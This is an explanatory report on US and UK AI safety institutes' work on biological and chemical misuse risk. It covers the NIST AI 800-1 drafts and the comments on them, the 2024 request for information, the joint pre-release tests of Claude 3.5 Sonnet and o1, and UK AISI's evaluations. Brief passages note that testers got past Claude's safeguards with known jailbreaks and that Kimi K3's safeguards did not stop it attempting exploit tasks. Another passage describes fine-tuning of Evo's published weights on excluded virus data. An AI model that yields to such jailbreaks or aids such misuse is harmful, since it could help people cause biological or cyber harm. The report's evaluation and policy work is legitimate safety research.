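| Risk limits | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
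| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Independence is one factor to consider |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent recipients with the power to reveal failings publicly | Other developers and companies, as appropriate |

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the first five changes as improvements but omits the other four, all of which give developers more freedom. The last two matter most for independent assurance. Under the first draft, people outside the company would have attacked the safeguards to test them, and outsiders would have been free to report problems. The second draft still recommends public reports, but the developer writes them.

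### Criticisms of scope and biological detail

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked US AISI to cover large biological models explicitly. They argued that ESM3 met every element of the order's definition. Its training data, for instance, included 2.78 billion proteins, more than a third of the publicly available unique protein sequences. They were less sure how dangerous such models are, and acknowledged that no public study had measured how much they add to misuse risk.

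They also explained why these models need their own guidance. A red team testing a chatbot mostly looks for dangerous information that experts already have, but one testing a biological model might produce dangerous information that nobody had before, and confirming it could require a hazardous experiment. This is a strong argument for separate tests. It also partly supports US AISI's decision to leave specialized models out of Appendix D, though it doesn't support offering nothing in their place.

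The center welcomed Appendix D in its comments on the second draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It still found the guidance "anchored on biosecurity risks from large language models", and repeated its request for a section on large biological models. It also wanted more biological detail in several places where the draft has only a partial answer:

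- It asked for stronger advice against testing models with real, transmissible pathogens. The draft notes that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies, which is a mild way to discourage something that could start an outbreak.
- It asked for studies of which safeguards work, for example by giving groups in an uplift study versions of the model with different safeguards. The draft recommends red-teaming safeguards and documenting how they reduce risk, but not this kind of comparison.
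- It asked for more on whether general-purpose models help people misuse specialized ones. The draft includes this among its capabilities but has no detailed test for it.
- It asked for more attention to accidents. Appendix D has one sentence on unintentional harm, while the main text excludes accidents altogether.

The center had asked US AISI to put pandemic risks first in its earlier comments. Appendix D gives some weight to this by noting that severity may matter most for agents that spread, but it doesn't rank the scenarios.

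In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated that at least 180 published models met the definition's requirements on size and training method, though few if any seemed to present serious risks. A cautious developer might do a lot of unnecessary work as a result. The researchers suggested naming models that were clearly in or out of scope, with 10^26 training operations as one possible marker, and applying parts of the guidance to biological design tools. US AISI kept the order's definition and did not add the marker.

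### Criticisms of thresholds, openness and independence

Schuett and colleagues also objected to the first draft's use of risk thresholds. Under that draft, a developer would estimate the probability and severity of harm and release the model only if the result was below its limit. They considered such estimates too unreliable to decide a release and preferred capability thresholds, where a developer releases a model only if it lacks a specified dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards against it. The second draft moves in this direction by matching capabilities to safeguards, but it doesn't require developers to specify in advance what level of capability would trigger the safeguards, which is why the two hypothetical companies could reach opposite decisions.

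On open models, they wanted developers to assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and not to publish them at all if the model was more capable than every existing one. The second draft has no such limit. It suggests offering a model through the developer's own servers first, to learn about its effects before anyone can download it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) likewise asked for guidance that suited both open and closed models. The center, part of the think tank ITIF, also wanted a way to report incidents after release. The first draft already had this in some form, and the second extends it to concerns from the public. The center asked US AISI to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, but Appendix D covers teams of people using a model,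 not teams of models. It also wanted the guidance to distinguish predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. Appendix D instead sorts capabilities by how harmful or useful they are.

Two smaller requests concerned feasibility and layout. SIIA, a software industry association, asked US AISI to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The second draft instead has a general note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. In its comments on the first draft, IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed arranging the objectives by the stages of a model's life. US AISI kept the objectives in their existing order but added a diagram of the stages.

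The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement". Its main remaining concern was independence. Employees have an interest in the outcome of a risk assessment, so CDT wanted outside experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and join red teams, and independent evaluators to get access to models before release. The draft recommends consulting experts at several of these points, but they can all be employees. CDT also asked US AISI to explain the purpose of each document it recommends, because a record for internal use needs a different form from one for the public. The draft gives a general purpose for documentation but no reason for each item. It also recommends that developers maintain users' privacy during monitoring, but CDT wanted it to recommend specific techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated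 data.

### The draft's standing

NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the guidance, did not immediately end work on it. When NIST updated its page on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, it left the comment period open.

The January 2025 text is a draft for public comment. It is voluntary, and a final version on the same terms would be too. The draft cites the order, NSM-25 and the National AI Initiative Act as its authority. Trump has since cancelled the first two, but a president cannot cancel the act in the same way because it is a law passed by Congress.

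## NIST's 2024 request for information on chemical and biological AI models

On 4 October 2024, US AISI asked the public how to test AI models built for chemistry and biology, and how to prevent their misuse. The request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register at 89 FR 80886. Such a request does not commit an agency to act, and US AISI said only that the responses, due by 3 December, "may inform" its approach to biosecurity. The request appears to be the only public inquiry the US center has made specifically into specialized models.

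Five responses show the range of advice it received:

- Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) runs to 32 pages and answers nearly every question.
- Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.
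- EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) gives the view of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership whose members include leading scientists and engineers in the field.
- CAIP's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Its summary makes five recommendations without citing supporting studies.
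- Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) comes from a nonprofit that the large AI developers support, and deals mainly with chatbots that use specialized models.

### How wide the definition is

US AISI defined a chem-bio AI model as one that can help people analyze, predict or generate "novel chemical or biological sequences, structures, or functions". Its examples include protein design tools and software that simulates experiments.

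The request covers a wide range of tools. One, from Integrated DNA Technologies, a company that sells DNA to laboratories, suggests guide sequences for CRISPR gene editing and checks whether they might cause unwanted edits. Another, ESM3, designs entire proteins. The request also covers autonomous experimental platforms, which operate laboratory equipment and can therefore produce physical substances as well as computer files.

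A wide definition has the advantage of covering dangerous tools that work in different ways. The Johns Hopkins researchers gave the example of a model that predicts how a disease will spread from the pathogen's genome. Such a model designs nothing, so the narrower term "biological design tool" would exclude it. The researchers wanted US AISI to widen the definition further by deleting "novel", because it is hard to tell whether a model's output is new and developers shouldn't have to prove that it is or isn't.

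The disadvantage is that the definition doesn't help testers choose what to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. At two weeks per tool, one person would need more than 40 years to test them all, and that excludes chemical tools.

Narrowing the definition to models that could produce something harmful wouldn't help either, because every chem-bio model could, as Batalis and Venkatram point out. The physics of protein stability are the same for a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can stabilize one can stabilize the other.

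It is also unclear whether chatbots count as chemical and biological AI models. The request's wording seems to include them, since many can explain a protein sequence, and Batalis and Venkatram discuss them as one of three main types. The Frontier Model Forum instead treated general-purpose models as a separate category.

US AISI's broad definition of chem-bio models was fine for a request for information, since hearing about too many tools did no harm, but it would be a poor basis for regulation. CAIP wanted the government to make evaluations of these models mandatory, and under this definition the mandate could cover the CRISPR software.

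### The questions and the main disagreements

US AISI asked 23 questions in five groups:

1. Assessment: which tests exist, whether methods such as red-teaming would work on these models, and whether one test could serve several types of model.
2. Mitigation: which safeguards developers could use, from the choice of training data to the release of the model, and how researchers should handle risky datasets.
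3. Interaction: what could go wrong when specialized models work with each other, with chatbots or with automated laboratories.
4. Existing defenses: whether the models strengthen or weaken measures such as the screening of DNA orders.
5. Future work: which research is most urgent, and what national AI safety institutes could contribute.

The four responses that dealt mainly with specialized models differed most on the first two groups.

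| Issue | Johns Hopkins | CSET | EBRC | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Those that meet any of three triggers | No cutoff, but tests should fit the type of model | Those above capability thresholds, which NIST should develop | Chem-bio models, with no stated limit |
| Who should test | Government or third parties, to support small developers | Not specified | External evaluators | Not specified |
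| Restricting data | Yes, for a small set of pathogen data | Cautious, because of the cost to research | Probably not feasible for public data | Not specified |
| Restricting models | Yes, for those with dangerous capabilities | One option among several | One option, though unpopular with academics | Possible licensing for some models |

### How to test a specialized model

Johns Hopkins and EBRC said that established tests for these models barely existed. The Johns Hopkins researchers thought developers could start with tests they already use to show how good their models are. ProteinGym, for example, contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, which testers compare with a model's predictions.

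ESM3's developers had already used ProteinGym as a safety test. They compared two versions of the model, one trained without potentially concerning viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins was not unduly harmed. Johns Hopkins wanted US AISI to develop this into a standard test for models that generate sequences or structures.

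Batalis and Venkatram warned that testers who look only at harmful tasks can't tell a safe model from a weak one, so the comparison with other proteins is essential. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on viral proteins. If it scores 70 on other proteins, the missing training data probably explains the gap. If it scores 20 on those too, the model is simply weak, and a better one trained on the same data might be more dangerous.

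EBRC's more basic concern was that computer tests did not yet reliably predict what works in a laboratory. ProteinGym partly avoids this problem because it checks models' predictions against experimental results. But a model that predicts the effects of mutations in known proteins won't necessarily design a new protein that works.

The sharpest disagreement was over uplift studies. EBRC wanted the government to prioritize them, partly because many developers will never add safeguards and officials need to know how much the unprotected tools help people. Johns Hopkins argued that such studies don't suit specialized models in isolation. In a chatbot study, the comparison group usually has only the internet, and the Johns Hopkins researchers saw no obvious equivalent for a protein design tool. They were also less worried about wider access to existing knowledge than about models creating dangers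 that weren't possible before.

The comparison group problem looks solvable. Testers could give some trained biologists the new tool and others the best older one, then ask both groups to improve a harmless enzyme. The other objection is harder to answer, because a direct test for new dangers might have to create one. Testers can avoid this by using harmless substitutes, but they then have to argue that the result carries over to dangerous ones.

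Johns Hopkins would use red teams mainly to attack safeguards, not to get dangerous designs out of a model. EBRC was more positive about red-teaming but wanted organizers to withhold the results until developers had time to fix the problems. Withholding results doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't recall the copies.

### Which models to test, and who should do it

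Under the Johns Hopkins proposal, a model would get extra scrutiny if its developer claimed it had a dangerous capability, if its training data included highly sensitive biological data, or if its training took more than 10^23 operations, the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110. The researchers wanted pandemic risks to come first, as they did in their comments on AI 800-1. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues had made the same argument a few months earlier in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

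Each trigger has a weakness. A developer can avoid the first by not advertising the capability, and the researchers expected many developers to avoid testing for fear of stigma. The second requires tools for detecting sensitive data in training sets, which the researchers asked US AISI to develop. The third misses small models, as the researchers acknowledged, but a small model could meet either of the other two.

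EBRC preferred to define dangerous capabilities first and then design tests for them, with separate thresholds for proteins, genomes and small molecules. This approach is more precise in principle, but EBRC proposed no thresholds and noted that a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker.

Both organizations saw a role for outside testers. EBRC's reason was that developers may rush an evaluation to release their tool sooner. Johns Hopkins was more concerned that the academic groups and small companies that build many of these models lack the money and expertise to run the kind of safety program that a large chatbot developer can. Government grants could therefore include money reserved for evaluation.

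Johns Hopkins also suggested that NIST write guidance for outside evaluators, and that developers treat those who follow it as trustworthy. US AISI would not check whether an evaluator followed the guidance, so the arrangement would give the public little assurance. The researchers preferred a proper system of trusted evaluators, if US AISI had the power to create one.

### Restricting data and weights

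The Johns Hopkins researchers wanted most biological data to remain open, except for certain data about pathogens that could cause a pandemic or be modified to cause one. Laboratories would not publish new data of this kind, but researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access.

Batalis and Venkatram doubted that anyone could cleanly separate dangerous data from useful data. Pathogen genomes, for example, also help scientists monitor new variants. They added that leaving a class of molecules out of training could make a model unable to recognize them, so a drug design model trained without toxins may fail to avoid designing one. They preferred that NIST improve the quality of biological data, partly because the United States is competing with China.

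EBRC considered access controls on publicly developed datasets "likely not feasible", because they would require researchers around the world to abandon a culture of open sharing. Its disagreement with Johns Hopkins was limited, since Johns Hopkins mainly wanted to control data that was new or not yet public, and EBRC could imagine controls on private data. EBRC's remaining objection was that other laboratories might produce the same data themselves.

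The evidence was mixed on whether leaving out training data limits what a model can do. Leaving out data made ESM3 worse at viral proteins. But Johns Hopkins also cited a study of OpenFold, a model that predicts protein structures, in which removing broad categories of protein shapes from the training data had little effect on how well the model predicted those shapes. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so neither settles what would happen with a new model.

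Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, is the best evidence that excluding data from training is not enough when a model's weights are public. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, but within weeks other researchers had used the published weights to train it further on such viruses. Johns Hopkins and EBRC both cited this case, but neither reported how capable the altered model became, so this does not show that it was dangerous.

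Johns Hopkins concluded that developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, or of models that users could easily modify to have them, and should instead offer access through a controlled service. According to EBRC, Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaFold 3, a structure prediction model, and limited users to 10 submissions a day. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review. The company later released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. ESM3's developers published only the smallest of their three models and made the others available on request.

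In both cases the developers compromised by giving researchers more access on request. That makes the Johns Hopkins proposal look workable for well-funded developers, though it would be a bigger change for everyone else. In a preliminary analysis, the Johns Hopkins researchers found that most biological models had open weights and that the vast majority were released without explicit discussion of biosecurity safeguards.

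Safeguards designed for chatbots do not transfer easily to biological models. Some detect dangerous requests written in ordinary language, so they would not work on a model that accepts only DNA sequences. CAIP warned that techniques for general-purpose models might not suit specialized ones, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reached a similar conclusion the following month.

### Models used together

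Johns Hopkins, EBRC, CAIP and the Frontier Model Forum all saw a risk in combinations of models. EBRC noted that two design tools might each pass a safety test and still be dangerous together. Testing every combination is impossible, since the 1,107 tools in the later count would make more than 600,000 pairs. Johns Hopkins proposed research into which combinations could produce a dangerous capability, so that evaluators could test those first.

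The Frontier Model Forum wanted separate studies of chatbots helping people use specialized models and chatbots operating those models by themselves. It acknowledged that researchers had done very little work on the threats involved.

The evidence on whether chatbots help people use biological design tools was limited and conflicting. Johns Hopkins cited a Microsoft demonstration in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using Rosetta, a protein design program. EBRC cited a RAND study as evidence that chatbots did not yet help much in combination with design tools. But Batalis and Venkatram say the RAND study was about planning a biological attack, and that differences in participants' expertise probably mattered more than access to a chatbot. Planning an attack is a different task from operating a protein design program, so the study only weakly supports EBRC's claim.

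### Screening and cooperation

The responses agreed most about existing defenses. A digital design is harmless until someone makes it, and most people would have to order the DNA. Johns Hopkins warned that companies may miss new designs because they check orders against known dangerous sequences. EBRC was already testing screening systems with AI-generated sequences. CAIP wanted the government to require gene synthesis companies to screen customers and orders, and to require the same of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. CSET recommended closer control of materials and services, which would also help against threats that don't involve AI.

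Johns Hopkins and EBRC wanted institutes in different countries to share evaluation methods. Johns Hopkins also asked US AISI to recruit more developers of biological models. US AISI's consortium already had a task force on chemical and biological risks, but it included few of these developers.

### What happened after the deadline

NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the responses, or any guidance or test results based on them. NIST announced the request in October 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development*. In May 2026, 17 months after the deadline, that page still listed the comment period as open.

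The only clear trace of the request is a citation in the second draft of AI 800-1, which appeared six weeks after the deadline for responses. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), published that March, asked NIST to "better characterize" the risks of specialized design tools. The consortium had sent NIST nine pages on the subject three months earlier.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 seven weeks after the deadline for responses, which may partly explain NIST's silence about them. But the US center kept biosecurity in its mandate, and its staff may have used the responses in work that NIST hasn't published.

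The center has since issued public notices on subjects other than specialized biological models. One was NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes another, in which the center looked for companies to run open-weight models for its evaluations.

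Some of the respondents' ideas have advanced elsewhere in government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. NIST must write the standards and test methods. The policy partly meets CAIP's first recommendation, but it applies only to buyers with federal funding.

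Johns Hopkins had less success with its proposal to adapt the government's policy on dangerous biological research so that experts would review risky models before anyone builds them. The White House replaced that policy in July 2026. The new version does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing design models, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. NIST does look at the risks of AI design tools, but as part of its DNA synthesis program. The November policy likewise puts the duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on model developers.

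## The joint US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

US AISI published its first test of a model's biological abilities while it was still collecting responses to its request for information. The report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, came out on 19 November 2024. A second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December. These were the first biological results any government published from testing a frontier model before release. UK AISI had also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which first made that test public.

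The institutes published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and their o1 report 13 days after OpenAI released that model. Both companies received the initial findings before releasing the models.

### Access and time

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving US AISI access to major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). British access began with a promise that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made to the prime minister in May 2023.

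Both reports describe the testing time only as a "limited period". SecureBio, by contrast, stated that it had access from 2 to 9 April for a private pre-release assessment in 2026, and that the model's biological content filter was off. The length of access matters because testers spend part of it fixing their own setup. For Claude, staff tried the tests on practice tasks, corrected the problems they found, and then ran the full set. For o1, they had to make more corrections and run the full set again.

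TIME reports that the UK government first asked the companies for their model weights. They refused, and the government settled for testing the models on the companies' servers. Some researchers worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, while UK AISI agreed not to enter classified information. US AISI's terms may have been different.

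The institutes also tested a version of o1 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. It lacked some of the final safeguards, which is no disadvantage in a test of capability, but it also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers built in ways for it to recover from errors, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

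### What the institutes did together and separately

The tests were only partly joint. The US and UK institutes ran what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "separate but complementary tests", but they helped each other with methods and interpretation and used the same basic design for agents. The reports on both models cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude report also covers safeguards, which both institutes could get around with known jailbreaks.

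In biology, only US AISI published its results. Both reports state that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", without giving a reason. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed this out on the day the Claude report was published. For o1, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with the biological section.

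The two institutes seem to have used different methods. US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions. According to TIME, UK AISI asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, argued that a model able to plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one. That seems right for general laboratory skills, but less certain for anything specific to the dangerous virus.

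Both institutes published results from their hacking tests. US AISI used 40 public challenges, while UK AISI used 47, including 32 private ones, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. A model could also have seen US AISI's biology questions in training, since anyone could download them.

### The LAB-Bench questions

US AISI took its biology questions from LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, which the research organization FutureHouse developed. The public version had 1,967 questions in eight categories, all about practical research. US AISI preferred it to textbook-style benchmarks because models already did about as well as experts on many of those, so slightly higher scores would reveal little. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level experts.

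US AISI ran its main tests on five of the eight categories, a total of 1,166 questions. It considered the first three categories in this table the most relevant to biological risk. The models had software tools only for SeqQA and CloningScenarios.

| Category | Questions | Subject | Largest 95% margin of error | Upgraded Claude against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | DNA and protein sequences | 4 points | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
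| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning how to combine pieces of DNA | 17 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Fixing laboratory procedures | 9 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Figures in research papers | 7 points | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Tables in research papers | 6 points | Similar | Similar |

One type of SeqQA question gives the model a DNA sequence and asks how long the pieces would be after a particular enzyme cuts it. The enzyme cuts wherever a certain short run of letters occurs, so the model has to find those places and count the letters between them. This is routine work in molecular biology, and ordinary laboratory software can do it.

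In one case, o1 answered 50, 876 and 74 letters when the correct lengths were 49, 876 and 75, and it got no credit. The model had apparently found both cutting sites but placed each cut one letter too late.

For ProtocolQA, the question writers put an error into a published laboratory procedure, and the model has to work out what went wrong. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI doubt that planted errors resemble the mistakes people really make, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

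### How certain the scores are

The two reports show the biology scores only in bar charts, without the numbers. US AISI describes the comparison with experts in words, as in the table above.

The charts do have error bars, each showing one standard error. US AISI calculated this by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, which gives an upper limit:

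largest standard error = 0.5 / √(number of questions)

For the 33 cloning questions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. Each question is worth 3 points, so the test could reliably detect only large differences in cloning ability. SeqQA, with 600 questions, was far more precise. These margins don't account for agent design, and a different design might have produced different scores on the same questions.

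US AISI also adjusted the expert scores. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, while US AISI made the models answer every one, so it gave the experts the credit that a random guess would earn on each question they skipped. For example, if experts faced 100 questions with four options each, skipped 20 and got 70 right, their score would rise from 70% to 75%. This may still slightly understate the experts' ability, since someone who is unsure can often rule out one of the options and do better than chance.

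US AISI also compared each model with others that were already public. It compared Claude with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and added the upgraded Claude to the group when it tested o1. Both new models performed about as well as the models they were compared with, and NIST warns that the smaller differences may fall within the margins of error. In the first test, the institutes also tuned their agents to suit the Claude models so that they would be unlikely to miss a big jump in ability, but this makes Claude's small leads over the OpenAI models hard to trust.

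### What the software tools changed

The experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI let the models write and run Python code, with packages for handling DNA sequences, designing primers (short pieces of DNA used to copy a longer one) and simulating cloning. Staff read trial runs and changed the setup where the models kept making the same errors.

Giving the model tools reversed one of the main findings. The upgraded Claude was significantly worse than experts at SeqQA without tools, but slightly better with them. Tools can help on these questions because a short program counts letters exactly, while a language model often miscounts them. US AISI concluded that results with tools are more realistic when tools make a large difference, because real users often have them.

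Tools also improved o1's SeqQA score, but it stayed below the experts' score and therefore below the upgraded Claude's score from a month earlier. The version of o1 tested was known to have trouble with tools, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at biology.

The effect on cloning was much smaller. US AISI found no clear benefit for Claude and only a marginal one for o1, although a 33-question test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

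Repeating the questions helped more. US AISI had o1 answer each cloning question 20 times with tools and counted only its most common answer. By this measure, o1 matched the experts. Repetition helps when the correct answer is the model's most likely one but the model doesn't give it every time. For example, if a model picks the right option 55% of the time and each of three wrong options 15% of the time, the most common of its 20 answers will be right more than 95% of the time. Users can do this without knowing the correct answer, as long as they can pay for 20 attempts.

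US AISI didn't repeat the exercise on SeqQA because the 12,000 runs needed for each model would have cost too much. Both institutes say they spent much less on testing than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

### Multiple choice and open answers

A model can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by eliminating bad options. To see how much this mattered in the o1 test, US AISI rewrote 200 SeqQA questions, 40 from each of five types, to remove the options. Scores generally fell, except on questions about how many pieces an enzyme would produce, where o1 and several other models each did about as well without the options as with them.

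Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, like the fragment lengths above. Given a list of options, a model that had calculated 50, 876 and 74 could choose the closest set, so multiple choice can make a model look more precise than it is. But marking the open answer completely wrong seems harsh, because an estimate off by one letter would still be useful for many purposes.

US AISI also ran LAB-Bench as its developers had, letting models decline to answer and giving them no tools. The models answered fewer questions than the experts and were less accurate on those they answered. This comparison favors the experts, who often used software that the models lacked.

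### What a reader could conclude about weapons risk

The reports support the fairly narrow conclusion that, in late 2024, two new models were about as good at these research questions as other leading models and worse than experts in most categories. On marginal risk, this suggests that neither release added much to what public models could already do on these tasks.

Claude's low scores in cloning and troubleshooting are only mildly reassuring. Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on such benchmarks is a good sign, while a good result is highly ambiguous. The scores were some evidence that Claude couldn't replace an expert adviser, but they came from a short test with basic tools. Within a month, US AISI had raised another model to expert level in cloning just by asking it repeatedly.

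The high SeqQA score is even harder to connect to weapons. FutureHouse didn't design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities, and US AISI says it tested only practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons. Scientists already use software for much of the work SeqQA tests. No one used either model to carry out an experiment, so the tests didn't measure uplift. US AISI suggested laboratory uplift studies as a better guide to real effects, particularly once models match experts on the questions. In the o1 report, it said it remained uncertain how the model's abilities might translate into real-world risks.

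The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that Claude's skill with sequences could help malicious actors engineer harmful agents, and called dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards "a terrible combination". It was right about the safeguards, but the joint report hadn't shown that Claude had dangerous biological capabilities, only that it could answer questions about sequences about as well as an expert with a computer.

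Both reports state that their results don't indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". Readers also had no way to tell whether UK AISI's unpublished findings were alarming, which is a serious gap in a public report on weapons-related abilities.

### LAB-Bench and joint testing since 2024

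By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning the best models were close to the highest possible scores. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since passed the human level on the cloning questions, but cautions that the human scores for that category have limitations.

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks and fixes several of the problems that US AISI ran into. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Some tasks provide a whole research paper instead of only the relevant figure, and others make the model find the paper itself. In the new cloning tasks, the model designs the complete procedure, and software simulates it to check whether it works. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task. LABBench2 would be a better test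 of research ability, but like its predecessor, it doesn't measure whether a model helps people cause harm.

The two institutes don't appear to have published another joint biological report since December 2024, although they had planned to follow the Claude test with more extensive tests after release. NIST describes a pilot in which the two institutes and Singapore's tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, but its benchmarks covered general skills, such as answering questions in 14 languages. UK AISI later published its own biological findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the US center has assessed Chinese models without UK AISI.

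The institutes worked together again in July 2026, on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them.

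This assessment is more informative than the 2024 biology sections in one respect, because it reports its main scores with 95% confidence intervals. NIST says the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but it gives no reason for leaving out biology. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That was the last chance to publish biological results while the company could still have kept the weights private.

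## The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological testing

UK AISI left its biological findings out of both joint reports in 2024, but it has published others on its own. The first came from exam-style questions in May 2024, and the latest are in two October 2026 papers on specialized biological tools. In between, its researchers moved from testing what models know to testing what people can do with a model's help. The later tests are better evidence about risk, but UK AISI has published far fewer details about them.

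### Expert questions

UK AISI (2024) published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Several models answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The questions covered basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. The experts who supplied the human baseline could search the web and had up to an hour, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had answered from memory.

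As with LAB-Bench, a low score would have been more informative than a high one. UK AISI later wrote that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

### From questions to long tasks

*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) explained why UK AISI wanted more than question sets. Short questions don't test whether a model can plan a long experiment. An average score across all of biology can hide a narrow field in which the model is very good. Experts also invent the questions instead of taking them from real conversations, so a right answer might not be one that a struggling user needs.

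The three researchers consider uplift studies the gold standard, and UK AISI had already run several by then. But these studies can take weeks, and companies release models too quickly for testers to run one for every new model. The researchers designed the long-form task as a faster substitute that a computer can score.

In a long-form task, the model writes complete instructions for a laboratory project. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times the length of an answer to an ordinary test question, and would take a human expert several hours to write. In the published example, the project is to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants through pollen.

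A second language model grades the answer from 0 to 10, using an expert-written rubric. It works up the rubric one level at a time and stops at the first level the answer fails. A score below 5 means the instructions lack something essential and the experiment would fail as written. UK AISI calls answers that score 5 or more "feasible". Stopping at the first failure gives a poor answer the same score as an excellent one with a single early gap, so the grader also awards partial credit for each correct element.

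On the petunia task, 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible, compared with 61% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came second. UK AISI published these results two weeks after declining to publish its biological findings on the same Claude model.

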